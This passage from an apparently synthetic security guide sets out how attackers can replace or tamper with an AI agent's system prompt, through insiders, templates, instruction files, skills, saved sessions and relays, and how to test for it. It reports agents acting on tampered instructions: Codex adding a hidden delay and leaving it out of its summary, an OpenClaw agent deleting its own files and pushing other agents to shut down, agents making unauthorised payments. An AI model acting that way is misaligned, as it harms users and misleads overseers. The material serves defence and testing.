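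The other product let users build agents from ready-made and custom tools. The testers ran their own code on its servers and found that files left by one run were still there in later runs. The testers do not report changing a stored prompt in either product, so the tests are evidence of weak isolation, not of prompt replacement.

It is easy to leave out the agent itself when listing who can write to the prompt. If an agent can run commands, and those commands can change the storage that holds its prompt, an outsider who can influence the agent may be able to rewrite its instructions. The testers in the Mondaq account used this kind of route when they had an assistant remove its own guardrails. The refund agent is safer here because none of its three tools can run commands or edit files.

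### Employees and contractors

An insider with edit rights can replace the prompt without first breaking into the system. The clearest public example involves Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that also replies to posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked about a baseball player's salary and received an explanation of the genocide claims and an anti-apartheid song.

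In a statement on the incident, reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The person had circumvented the company's review process for prompt changes. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to add checks so that employees could not modify them without review, and to have staff monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

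The statement does not say that an employee made the change, although the promised checks on employees strongly imply it. VentureBeat notes that xAI gave no names and did not explain exactly what had changed or how it got past the review. Grok generated replies to users blaming a rogue employee, but these add nothing to the company's account because a model has no independent information about who edited its prompt.

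Unlike the Lilli case, this one involved both unauthorised access and a visible effect. xAI confirmed that Grok had run on instructions the company had not approved. The known damage was to public discussion and to xAI's reputation. Platformer reports that the replies stopped within a few hours and that many were deleted. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI reversed the change. There is no sign that anyone used Grok to move money or take private data.

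The Grok change was also unusually easy to notice, because the bot replied in public and the new instruction affected conversations where it made no sense. The refund agent's conversations are private, and changing the payee would not affect its replies, so a shop could take longer to notice.

Three months earlier, Grok's prompt had contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that users found it because they could read the prompt, and that xAI then removed it. The company's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI, and he argued that the episode showed the value of keeping prompts open. Public prompts helped here, but only after the change had gone live and someone had read the text and objected.

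In a third episode, in July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". This time, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI traced the behaviour to an update of code that the bot depended on. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* adds that, by xAI's account, an outdated instruction had slipped into the system prompt. Although this was a mistake and not an attack, it matters for a review because anyone who can edit the code that assembles the prompt can change the prompt without opening the prompt file.

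A list of insiders should therefore include programmers, people with access to the prompt editor, and contractors and former employees whose accounts still work. The deployer needs to know which of them can publish a change alone. Having a review process is not enough, because one person could apparently get around xAI's. The reviewer can ask someone with edit rights to try to publish a harmless change to a test copy of the agent without approval, and see whether the system blocks it.

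### Templates and configurations from suppliers

Deployers rarely write a system prompt from scratch. They may start from a template that came with the software, copy one from an article, or import a complete agent configuration with a prompt, tools and tool descriptions. The author of that text has some influence over the agent, and so does anyone who can alter the text before the deployer installs it.

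*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* was an early warning about tampering with templates, in that case to make a safety filter reject legitimate requests. The researchers searched automatically for short insertions with no obviously harmful meaning, since the victim might read the template. Insertions of about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3, a safety filter made by Meta, block more than 97% of requests.

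The experiments measured the effect of an altered template that was already in place. They did not test whether an attacker could put it there through a software flaw or phishing, and they covered blocked requests rather than misdirected tool calls. The result is relevant here mainly because it shows how small an effective change to a template can be.

Kaya and colleagues have since shown that many site owners were running agents on instructions written largely by someone else. Of the 219 system prompts they extracted from live chatbots, 76% were minor variations on templates from the plugin's supplier or from other sources. The supplier also provided ready-made instructions for tools, which its plugin inserted into the system prompt.

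One change by a supplier or template author could reach a large number of businesses, though nothing in the study suggests that any of them had acted maliciously. The supplier of the most popular plugin showed this harmlessly when it introduced stricter default prompts after the researchers' report. Its default tool instructions stayed weak, so every deployer who relied on them had the same weakness. When the researchers had a language model rewrite such instructions with explicit rules against misuse, the success rate of their attacks fell by 40% to 75%.

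If a deployer copies a template once, a careful reader can check it before it is installed, and later tampering at the source won't affect the copy. If the software fetches new versions automatically, the supplier can change the template for as long as the agent runs. The deployer should find out whether templates update automatically and, if so, whether an update shows the changed wording or only a new version number.

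Reading a template is necessary even if it works well when tried out, because a poisoned prompt can leave answers to ordinary questions as good as before, as *PARASITE* found with GPT-4o-mini. A short template is easier to check than a long one.

### The refund agent's review

Suppose the shop's refund agent runs on a commercial chat plugin that keeps each conversation in the customer's browser. The shop's instructions are in the website's database, and the plugin adds tool instructions that its supplier updates automatically. Three employees and a contractor edit the shop's instructions through one shared login.

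The browser should be the shop's first concern, because an outsider needs no prior access to attack there. The damage would be limited to conversations the attacker starts, but each one could cost the shop money because the refund tool accepts any payee. The shared login comes next, because a single leaked password could let an attacker redirect every customer's refund. The record could not show which of the four people made the change, or whether any of them did. The shop can easily fix this by giving each person a separate account and requiring a second person to approve edits.

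The database and the supplier take more work. The shop can ask its web developer to stop the public website's database account from writing to the prompt. It has less control over the supplier's updates, but it can ask to approve them before they take effect. It can later compare hashes, which are short fingerprints of the text, to help confirm that the prompt in use is still the one it approved.

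| Text that reaches the model | Where it is | Who can write to it | Foothold an outsider needs | Record of a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation history, including any forged system message | The customer's browser | Any visitor | None beyond opening the chat | None in the plugin's dashboard; the model provider's log may show the full request |
| Shop's instructions, through the database | A table in the website's database | The website's own database account and the web developer | A flaw in the website that allows writing to the database | None, because the shop has not switched on change logging |
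| Shop's instructions, through the admin panel | The same table | Three employees and a contractor, each without approval | The shared password | Time of the last edit, but not the person or the earlier text |
| Supplier's tool instructions | The plugin's files, which update automatically | The supplier's staff | Access to the supplier's system for releasing updates | A new version number, without the changed wording |

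## Finding where the prompt can be replaced: user machines, intermediaries and hosts

The invented shop's web developer maintains the website with a coding agent, which reads files, edits code and runs commands on the developer's laptop. The shop's review has not yet covered this agent, even though it can change the website and, through the website, the refund agent's prompt. Some of the coding agent's instructions come from files on the laptop, and its requests may pass through another company's server on their way to the model. The review's four questions apply to those files and that server too.

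The reviewer also has to find out which role each text has when it reaches the model, because changing a file is prompt replacement only if the harness loads the file in the system role. Products differ on this, and a file's name is not enough to determine its role.

### Instruction files in a project

Many coding agents look for an instruction file in the project they are working on. The file describes how the project is organised and which conventions the agent should follow. For Codex and similar tools, it is named AGENTS.md. Anyone who can change the project can change this file, and so can software that runs inside the project.

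NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which software changed an agent's instructions. The company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, wrote a malicious library and a small program that depended on it. A developer then asked Codex to change the program's greeting. While Codex was building the project, the library overwrote AGENTS.md with the team's instructions. Codex added a five-minute delay to the program and left the old greeting in place. It then opened a pull request, a proposal to merge the new code, with a summary that did not mention the delay.

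To the developer, this would look like a ventriloquist attack. Codex used its ordinary permissions to do something nobody had authorised, and its report gave no sign of it. Someone who read the code as well as the report would still have seen the delay.

The attack is hard to set up because the attacker's code must already be running in the environment where the agent works. OpenAI concluded in August 2025 that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised library, and it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this assessment fair but says the attack adds a new dimension to an old risk. Both assessments hold, because a malicious library can do damage without an agent, but by changing the instruction file it can make the damage look like the agent's answer to the developer's own request.

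The planted file left little trace in the project's history because the version-control system was not tracking it. Deleting it would probably not have ended the attack, because Codex starts each task in a new isolated environment and the library could write the file again each time.

Whether this was prompt replacement depends on the role Codex gives the file. AGENTS.md is separate from the main instructions that Bolin described, and NVIDIA describes it as trusted context without giving its role. If the text arrives below the system role, this is prompt injection. The role had little effect on the outcome here, since Codex followed the file instead of the developer's request. It matters more for the defence, because a check that covers only the system prompt would miss a file that enters elsewhere. A reviewer can find the role by capturing one complete request to the model and checking the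 role marker before the file's text. An update to the harness may change the role.

Other material clearly ranks below the system prompt. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a code assistant that lets users attach files or web pages as context. The attached text reaches the model after the system prompt, in the same role as the user's messages, so a poisoned attachment there is prompt injection.

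An outsider may get the necessary foothold just by persuading a developer to open a project. Coding agents ask the developer whether to trust an unfamiliar project, and Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) examines what that trust allows. In both Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, settings inside a trusted project could start one of the project's own programs before the developer had typed anything, and neither product asked for approval of the command. A program with the developer's rights could presumably edit instruction files, though the tests showed only that the program could run.

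Attackers already use this kind of lure. Datadog Security Labs cites Microsoft's description of a campaign in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to open malicious projects in a code editor. It also cites three malicious software packages that installed commands for Claude Code to run whenever someone reopened an affected project.

Codex now has a partial safeguard for such start-up commands. It hashes each command's definition and skips the command until the user has reviewed it. But the hash does not cover the scripts the command refers to, so someone could alter a script without triggering another review. The same gap can arise with an approved prompt that tells the agent to read other files.

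### Skills and tool descriptions

Add-on packages, such as skills, can put text directly into the system prompt. A skill begins with metadata, including its name and a description of when to use it. According to HiddenLayer's *A Security Framework for Coding Agents and their Harnesses* (2026), harnesses often load this metadata into the system prompt before any of the skill's code runs. Permissions or trigger conditions hidden in the metadata can change how the agent behaves, and may not appear in the parts of a skill that users and marketplaces usually review.

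Tool descriptions raise the same problem. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI systems, reports that harnesses frequently copy the tools' definitions into the system prompt, but it gives no figures for how common either practice is. Anthropic's developer guide independently confirms that tool definitions go into the system prompt in the Claude API.

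The author of a skill or tool can therefore write part of the system prompt for every agent that loads it. An outsider must either get someone to install a malicious package or take over a legitimate package that people already use. If a skill is stored on the user's machine, a reviewer can read its metadata and keep a copy for comparison. A remote MCP server can change its descriptions after the user has approved it, and the deployer has no record of the old wording unless the harness saves it.

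Hostile text can also spread from one project to another. HiddenLayer showed this in earlier research with an attack that began as prompt injection. The attack disguised instructions as a licence notice that coding agents had to preserve, and the agents copied them into every repository they modified.

### Agents that can edit their own instructions

Some agents can rewrite the files that contain their instructions. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied such agents for two weeks while twenty AI researchers used them and tried to make them fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that connects a model to files, a command line and messaging services. Each had its own virtual machine and exchanged messages on Discord. Four used the open model Kimi K2.5, and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

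OpenClaw keeps an agent's operating rules, persona and notes in separate text files and adds them to the model's input on every turn. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenClaw's system prompt documentation for this, so changing these files counts as prompt replacement. The agent can modify all of them, which lets its owner adjust it by talking to it, but an impostor whom the agent accepts as its owner can do the same.

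One researcher tested this on Ash, an agent that used Kimi K2.5 and belonged to a colleague named Chris. Ash had refused the researcher's requests for sensitive information about other users and referred them to its owner. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris". The impersonation failed in the same channel because every Discord account has a fixed ID, and Ash compared the account's ID with the one it had seen earlier.

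The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation from there, and it accepted the display name without checking the ID. It followed the researcher's instructions to delete its persistent files, including those that stored its memory, tool settings and character. The researcher also got it to change its name and reassign administrative access.

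This was a prompt injection that led to prompt replacement. The false messages were confined to one private channel, but OpenClaw would load the altered files in every conversation, including those with the real owner. By default, OpenClaw also starts a turn every 30 minutes without a message from anyone, so an agent could act on altered instructions unprompted. (These scheduled turns often failed during the study.)

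This attack was demonstrated only once, after several researchers had tried and failed to impersonate the owner. The two Claude agents rejected a different impersonation, in which a researcher emailed them from his own address and claimed that someone had stolen their owner's accounts. But they checked the claim by asking the owner's Discord account, which a real thief would have controlled. Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's fixed ID to the agent's instructions. That would help against a false display name, but the rule would be in a file that the agent can edit.

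A second test on Ash involved rules kept outside the agent's files. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to save a link to it in its memory file. The researcher could still edit the document, which was on a website, and later added "holidays" with their own rules of conduct and a list of banned members. After being reminded to consult the document, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down and removed people from the server. It also shared the link with other agents without being asked.

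Ash's own files contained the link but not the hostile rules, which reached the model when the agent opened the document. This was therefore indirect prompt injection, and the saved link made it persist. Comparing the agent's files with their approved versions could reveal the link but not later edits to the document. The reviewer should therefore list every outside document that the instructions refer to and everyone who can edit it.

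Text that only claims authority may have much less effect than a real change to the files. In another test, a researcher sent an agent messages disguised as configuration changes and administrator commands, and the agent refused more than 14 variations.

Coding agents can have similar powers over their own files. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Google's Gemini CLI 0.62.0. The title refers to the most privileged level of a computer processor, because these agents run by default with all the rights of the user who starts them. Each agent ran in a sealed test environment with the same model, gpt-6.1-sol.

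With approval prompts switched off, each agent wrote to its own settings file in all five runs. The tests did not cover whether the software then adopted the new settings. In all three products, text that an agent wrote to its memory files returned to the model's input in the next session. A note in the user's general memory file loaded in every project. Deleting the file left a copy of the text in the saved session transcript.

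A restriction on one tool may not protect an instruction file. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, but in all five runs with a real model the agent wrote the file through the command line, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. The reviewer needs to know what the command line can write to. The list of writers should also include any sub-agents, the helper agents that a main agent starts. In all 45 runs of another test, sub-agents could write outside the project folder exactly when the main agent could.

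The OpenClaw agents kept their files under version control, which gave their owners a history of changes. That history is useful against mistakes, but an agent with unrestricted command-line access could presumably alter it too. Unlike the refund agent, the shop developer's coding agent may be able to edit its own instructions, depending on its settings.

### Saved sessions

Coding agents save a transcript of each session. When a user resumes a session, the harness loads the transcript back into the model's input, so anyone who can edit the saved file can change what the model receives as the earlier conversation.

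Li and colleagues added a forged record to saved sessions in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. When the record followed the transcript's format, all three tools loaded it as a user message in all eight runs. They ignored a badly formatted record in all six runs. The tools therefore checked the record's format but not its origin. The chat plugins that trusted a history stored in the visitor's browser had a similar weakness.

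The forged text enters as a user message, so this is prompt injection, though a coding agent's main job is to do what its user asks. The experiment showed that the forged message reached the model, but it did not show that the model obeyed it.

In these tests, none of the products carried over the permission mode from the earlier session. This is a safeguard, because a user who had switched off approval prompts would have to switch them off again. A scheduled task did carry over in Claude Code, but it did not run in the non-interactive mode used for the test.

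An outsider needs write access to the user's files, so Li and colleagues do not regard the behaviour as an exploit in itself, though they did notify the vendors. The agent can sometimes provide that access: with approval prompts off, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts, so a prompt injection in one session might leave a false user message for the next. Gemini CLI did not do this, but only because an unrelated filter blocked the command.

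The attack affects one user and one saved session, but it is hard to investigate afterwards because the transcript is also the product's main record of what happened. Someone who reads it later would see the forged message as if the user had typed it.

### Proxies and model routers

A request may pass through several computers between the harness and the model. Companies often run a gateway that distributes requests among models and tracks costs. Other businesses run public relays, also called routers, and sell access to many models through one account, often at lower prices. Li and colleagues used a relay in their experiments, partly to keep their access key out of the test environment.

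These services can read the prompt despite encryption, because encryption protects each connection separately. The router decrypts the request, reads it, and encrypts it again for the next connection. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the router has the complete prompt, the response and all tool inputs and outputs in readable form while it handles the request. It can replace the system prompt in every request without changing the copy in the deployer's database.

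A relay can also leave the request alone and change the response. For example, it might swap the model's tool call for its own, which the harness would run with the deployer's credentials. In the formula T = A(S, U, H, C), the relay changes the action T instead of the system prompt S. This is not prompt replacement, because the model received the right instructions and responded to them properly. But the harm may be the same, and the agent cannot detect the change from the response alone.

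In *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026), Hanzhi Liu and five co-authors built a research proxy that carried out four classes of attack of this general kind against four public agent frameworks. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) summarises their survey of 428 routers, in which nine (about 2%) inserted malicious tool calls into responses and 18 misused credentials that passed through them. These figures show that some relay operators, or people who have compromised their relays, tamper with traffic, but not how many replace system prompts.

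*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) later looked for tampering from the customer's side by testing 20 relays that sold access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. The study examined 3,332 responses to ordinary requests for code and set-up instructions and confirmed no malicious insertions. This does not contradict the survey of 428 routers, which used different samples and tasks. A malicious relay might also leave responses unaltered when it detects a test, or attack only when an agent has valuable credentials.

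For identical requests, five of the 20 relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did, and at one relay the extra tokens appeared in the bill. An added system prompt would produce a surplus like this, and even 4,200 tokens is enough for several pages of instructions. A different method of counting could also explain it. Wu and colleagues could not determine the cause because they saw only what the relays returned.

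The researchers also compared the relays' answers to factual questions with answers from the official services. They found differences for at least one model at seven of the ten cheaper relays and at two of the ten that charged the official price or more. Changed instructions could cause such differences, but so could a substituted model or different settings. When they repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, the verdict changed for seven of 35 combinations of relay and model, so one clean test is weak evidence of how a relay will behave later.

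Four relays returned tool calls in the first round even though the requests had disabled tools, and none did in the second. The researchers did not run the calls. An agent whose harness ran every tool call it received would have run them, regardless of the deployer's settings.

A deployer who reviews this path should list every service that decrypts a request, including the company's own gateway and any relay that a plugin supplier uses. The people who run each service can change the prompt, and so can anyone who breaks into it. An outsider may not need to break in if a low price can attract the deployer to a malicious relay. The attack affects everyone whose requests take that route and lasts until the deployer chooses another one. Nothing in the deployer's storage changes, so its logs would still show the approved prompt being sent. A difference in token counts may be a clue, but whoever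 runs the relay could avoid it by using a replacement of about the same length.

Every route ends at the model's provider, which can also add instructions, as OpenAI does with its own system message for Codex. A deployer who doesn't run the model has to trust the provider with this ability.

### The operator of the machine

The harness assembles the model's input on a computer, and whoever operates that computer can change the input. The operator may be a cloud company, a firm that runs agents for its customers, or an administrator in the deployer's own organisation. The argument for including operators in the review is based on how the software works, not on a recorded attack.

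In Shapira and colleagues' study, the agents ran on virtual machines rented from a cloud provider, and the researchers managed them through a custom dashboard protected by an access token. When an agent could not complete its own set-up, the researchers sometimes let a separate coding agent work directly on its machine. The cloud provider, anyone with the token and the coding agent therefore all had a possible route to the instruction files.

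An operator with full control can also copy the agent's access keys. In tests by Li and colleagues, even an ordinary program could read keys from the settings of another program run by the same user. Replacing the prompt is more useful than copying keys to an operator who wants the agent's actions to look normal, because the calls still come from the expected machine and the harness's code doesn't change.

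Users operate the software that runs on their own laptops and phones. A user who knew how could remove the deployer's rules before the request left the device, as with requests assembled in a browser. A prompt meant to restrain users therefore needs to be on a machine they do not control.

The operator can also alter local records and change any program on the machine that reports whether the prompt matches the approved version. Outsiders therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's word. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes specialised hardware in routers to provide such evidence, and the VET framework, covered in "Checking that the agent runs its approved prompt", addresses the problem for agents.

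### Ranking the settings

The table combines the two halves of the review. It starts with the settings where an outsider can most easily gain a foothold, and orders those with similar footholds by wider reach, then longer persistence. The ranking is a judgement about typical deployments, so a reviewer should adjust it to the product. For the shop, the customer's browser is still the easiest way in, but the developer's coding agent also deserves attention because it can write to the website that stores the refund agent's prompt.

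| Setting | Foothold an outsider needs | Reach | Persistence | Role of the hostile text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that can edit its own instructions | A message that the agent accepts as its owner's | Everyone who uses the agent | Until someone restores the files | System in OpenClaw |
| Customer reviews copied into the prompt | Ability to post a review | Customers who ask about that product | Until someone removes the review | System in some plugins |
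| Conversation history kept in the browser | None beyond opening the chat | The attacker's own conversation | That conversation only | System or assistant |
| Proxy or model router | A relay that the deployer chooses, or a break-in at one | Everyone whose requests pass through it | Until the deployer changes the route | Any |
| Skills and tool descriptions | A package or tool server that someone installs, or control of an existing one | Everyone whose agent loads it | Until someone removes it | Often system |
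| Project instruction file | Permission to change the project, or code that runs inside it | Everyone whose agent works on the affected copy | As long as the file, or the code that rewrites it, remains | Depends on the product |
| Admin panel | A stolen password | All users | Until someone restores the prompt | System |
| Prompt in a database | A flaw that allows writing to the database | All users | Until someone restores the prompt | System |
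| Supplier's templates and updates | Access to the supplier's release system | All users of every deployer that installs the update | Until a corrected version arrives | System |
| Saved session | Write access to the user's files | One user | Each time the user resumes that session | User |
| Employee or contractor | Help from someone with edit rights; an insider needs nothing more | All users | Until someone reverses the change | System |
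| Operator of the machine | Full control of the machine | Everyone who uses the agents on it | As long as the agents run there | Any |

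## Testing how an agent behaves under a replaced prompt

A deployer can know who is able to write to a system prompt without knowing what the agent would do under a hostile one. The model might refuse, because replacing the prompt doesn't remove its refusal training. Published experiments suggest that this protection is unreliable and hard to predict. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026), for example, reports refusals in only 27% of trials with a tampered system prompt.

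### Altered prompts and wrong answers

Guo and Cai tested altered system prompts on mathematics, coding, logic and language tasks, using both ordinary language models and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They assume an attacker who can rewrite the system prompt but cannot change the model or control what users ask. The first version of the study, from May 2025, describes four strategies.

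The simplest replacement prompt tells the model to distort its result. For example, if the model scores the mood of a sentence from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), the attacker can tell it to lower every score by a fixed amount.

The attacker can also corrupt the worked examples that many system prompts contain. If the examples give low scores to cheerful sentences about the weather, the model will tend to score similar sentences too low. In a session that keeps its history, the attacker can strengthen the effect by sending a few chosen messages at the start. Later sentences may then get low scores even if they contain nothing from the examples.

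The last strategy is harder to see because the examples reach correct answers by faulty reasoning, so someone who checked only the answers in a prompt template would approve it. An example might conclude that 9.8 is greater than 9.7 because 8 is greater than 7, which treats the digits after the decimal point as a whole number. The same method would wrongly make 7.18 greater than 7.8, because 18 is greater than 8.

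Guo and Cai report that the attacks worked across a wide range of tasks and needed no jailbreak. The attacks still worked when users asked the model to reason step by step, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. Under a poisoned prompt, both this method and retrieval-augmented generation, which supplies the model with relevant documents, improved accuracy much less than usual. This is probably because the model reasons from whatever instructions it has, so a refund agent that thinks carefully about each payment would also apply the attacker's payee rule carefully.

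All these tasks end in a text answer. The results show that models will work from a corrupted prompt, but they don't measure how often an agent would make an unauthorised tool call.

### One corrupted agent in a group

Some deployers divide a job among several agents, each with its own system prompt. If an attacker replaces one of those prompts, the other agents might catch the resulting errors.

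Huang, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025), using six existing systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old models. In one set of experiments, a language model rewrote one agent's profile so that the agent kept its normal function but introduced errors that would be hard for the other agents to spot. In another, the researchers left the profile alone and inserted errors directly into the agent's messages. The systems wrote code, solved arithmetic puzzles, translated sentences and judged the quality of texts.

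The damage depended on how the group was organised. Performance fell by 23.7% in linear groups, where each agent passes its work to the next, and by 10.5% in flat groups, where all the agents talk to one another. It fell by only 5.5% in hierarchical groups, where a higher-level agent oversees others that also talk among themselves. Huang and colleagues attribute this smaller loss to the agent at the top, which receives several versions of the same answer and can discard a bad one. Their conclusion gives larger losses for hierarchical groups, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, so the exact figures are less reliable than the ranking, which was the same for both models and both methods.

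Corrupting an agent that assigns work did more harm than corrupting one that carries it out. In a simulated software company, the code score fell to 22.0 with a corrupted product manager and to 26.8 with a corrupted programmer.

The more worrying result for a deployer is that rewriting an agent's profile did more damage with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5. The average loss was 18.2% with GPT-4o and 11.4% with GPT-3.5. When the researchers inserted errors into messages instead, the loss was about the same with both models (11.3% and 12.1%). GPT-3.5 tended to lose track of its instruction to make errors and to accept other agents' corrections, whereas GPT-4o followed the corrupted profile more closely.

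Two remedies worked well. The researchers told every agent to challenge the work it received, and they added an inspector that checked and corrected each message. In one linear group, a rewritten profile had cut the coding score from 76.2 to 43.3, and the two remedies together raised it to 75.0. But both remedies consist largely of prompts, so an attacker who can edit every agent's prompt can remove them. Agents can also notice bad code when it fails to run, but they can't notice a payment to the wrong account unless they know which account is right.

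Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *TAMAS*, came closer to the ventriloquist case because their agents had tools. *TAMAS* is a benchmark of 300 attacks, 50 of each of six types, on groups of four agents that work in news, education, finance, healthcare or law. Three of the types add malicious instructions to system prompts:

- A Byzantine agent gives false or irrelevant output, or misuses its tools.
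- Colluding agents work together towards the attacker's goal.
- Contradicting agents have similar jobs and give conflicting information to derail the task.

The researchers ran ten models in three set-ups of AutoGen, a framework for building groups of agents. In the first, a central orchestrator assigns the work; in the second, the agents take turns in a fixed order; and in the third, each agent chooses who goes next. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged across the ten models using the published scores.

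| Attack through the system prompt | Central orchestrator | Fixed order | Agents choose who goes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byzantine agent | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Colluding agents | 4% | 13% | 3% |
| Contradicting agents | 10% | 23% | 14% |

The collusion figures are low partly because of the scoring, since in several cases one agent completed its malicious task and the other did not. A fixed order was the weakest arrangement against agents that colluded or contradicted one another, but the arrangement made almost no difference against a single Byzantine agent.

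*TAMAS* counts refusals separately from attempts that fall short. More than half of its Byzantine attacks failed, but hardly ever because an agent refused. In 28 of the 30 combinations of model and set-up, agents refused none of the 50 Byzantine cases, and the highest refusal rate was 8%. A deployer who counted every failed attack as good judgement by the model would be misled, because a more capable model might carry out the attacks that these models attempted and failed to complete.

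The benchmark also gave the compromised agents extra tools for the attack, which a ventriloquist attacker does not get. Its success rates are therefore a poor guide to what a real agent would do with its ordinary tools. The refusal rates are more informative, because the agents rarely refused even when they had tools made for malicious use.

### Why refusal is uneven

Developers train models to refuse requests that look harmful, but the same operation can look harmful or harmless depending on the instructions around it. An order to steal customers' refunds is easy to recognise, but if the prompt only says to send refunds to a particular account, the refund agent has no way to find out whether this is theft or the shop's arrangement with a new payment company.

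*Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) describes two such cases in OpenClaw, a harness that keeps an agent's instructions and notes in editable text files. In the first, the attacker planted a false note about how the owner usually handled refunds, and the agent treated a batch of unauthorised refunds as routine. In the second, the attacker added a backup address to the owner's profile. When the owner later asked for a backup of some settings, the agent uploaded credentials to that address. It recognised that uploading credentials was sensitive, but took the address to be authorised.

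In the second case, the agent lacked a trustworthy record of which addresses its owner had approved. Its values were not obviously at fault, and more caution about credentials in general would not have supplied that record. An agent can check a false claim about an order against the order database, but it often has no independent record for checking a preference about whom to trust.

Training a model to follow the instruction hierarchy makes prompt replacement more dangerous, because the model learns to prioritise the system prompt, whoever wrote it. GPT-4o's greater obedience to a corrupted profile is consistent with this, though Huang and colleagues did not separate the effect of such training from other differences between the models.

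A model may carry out a request even when it recognises the harm. In one *TAMAS* case, an agent noted that a request to delete all quiz records might be malicious and then deleted them. Gupta and colleagues similarly found that models made unsafe tool calls for requests they had refused in chat.

Making the model more suspicious is not enough, because an agent that refused every unfamiliar payee would block both the attacker and customers whose cards have expired.

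### The case for relying on better models

This problem could plausibly shrink as models improve. A better model might notice that a payment rule makes no business sense. It might also be cautious enough to pass the case to staff when it is unsure, which it can do without knowing who owns the account.

Nguyen and Husain ran each attack on five models and found that some models refused attacks that others carried out, so the choice of model matters. All the models that Zhan and colleagues tested refused plain instructions to extract personal information from users. In *TAMAS*, closed models resisted indirect prompt injection better than open ones. With a central orchestrator, the attack succeeded in 15.6% of cases on closed models and 39.2% on open ones. However, the *TAMAS* result concerns retrieved content, so it does not apply to a replaced prompt.

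In *TAMAS*, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, scored 91.5 out of 100 for safety across all six attack types when its agents worked in sequence under CrewAI, another framework. Kavathekar and colleagues attribute its strong results there largely to refusals, though it still completed 72% of harmless tasks. The same model scored only 13.9 in AutoGen's fixed-order set-up. If the harness can make that much difference, a refusal rate measured in one product is weak evidence about another product that uses the same model.

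This one model also affects the comparison between frameworks. With a central orchestrator, the average safety score was 37.1 for CrewAI and 32.1 for AutoGen. CrewAI's apparent advantage disappears for the six other models that ran in both frameworks, which averaged 30.5 in CrewAI and 30.9 in AutoGen.

Better models will probably refuse more openly dishonest instructions. It is much less clear whether they will refuse a plausible business rule, because the attacker controls the text they would use to judge whether the rule is legitimate. The replaced prompt can even include an instruction not to pass such cases to staff. For routine operations like payments, a deployer should treat the model's judgement only as possible extra protection and measure it in the product itself.

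### A safe test for one's own agent

The shop can measure this on a staging copy, a separate installation that serves no customers. The copy should use the same model version, harness, tool names and tool descriptions as the live agent, because each can affect what the model does. Its credentials should work only on test systems, and its orders should be fictional. The altered prompts must stay in the staging copy, in storage the live harness never reads.

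The tester then chooses a marker action, a harmless act that stands in for the real harm. The refund agent could pay an account that exists only in the test payment service, the shop's coding agent could create an empty file with a particular name, and an email assistant could write to a mailbox the testers own. Nothing the model can read should label the marker as a test, because a model that detects a test may behave differently.

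A marker can overstate the danger, because an agent that creates an empty file when told to might still refuse to delete a customer database. The problem is smaller for the refund agent, because a payment to the marker account looks just like a payment to a thief to the model.

The tester should write several altered prompts, covering a complete replacement, a small edit to the payee rule and a rule that applies only under a condition, and should write versions of each with different justifications. An openly dishonest version is also useful for checking whether the agent ever refuses. Nguyen and Husain tested five variations of each attack and ran each variation three times on each model. That design is sensible, but three runs are too few to measure a low failure rate.

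The tester should run each customer request twice, once under the approved prompt and once under an altered one. Each run needs a fresh session with the same order data, model settings and starting state. The approved run is the baseline. If the agent sometimes pays the wrong account under the approved prompt, the tester shouldn't blame those errors on the altered one. Once the two runs make different calls, they receive different results and may diverge further, so the tester should compare all the calls in each run.

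The score should come from the tool log, including the full arguments, and not from the agent's replies. The test payment service should keep its own log, which the agent cannot edit. Adapting the categories in *TAMAS* gives the shop a simple scheme:

| What the log contains | Score |
|---|---|
| A refund to the customer's card and no other payment | Authorised |
| A completed payment to the marker account | Unauthorised |
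| An attempt to pay the marker account that fails, for example because of a wrong order number | Attempted |
| No refund call, because the agent declined or passed the case to staff | Refused or escalated |

When the test is meant to judge the model, an attempted payment should count as unauthorised even if it fails, because the agent still tried to make it. The tester should also record the agent's replies, but separately. The tester can judge most runs by comparing payee numbers, without a second model. *TAMAS* used both a model as judge and checks on tool calls because its logs were more complicated.

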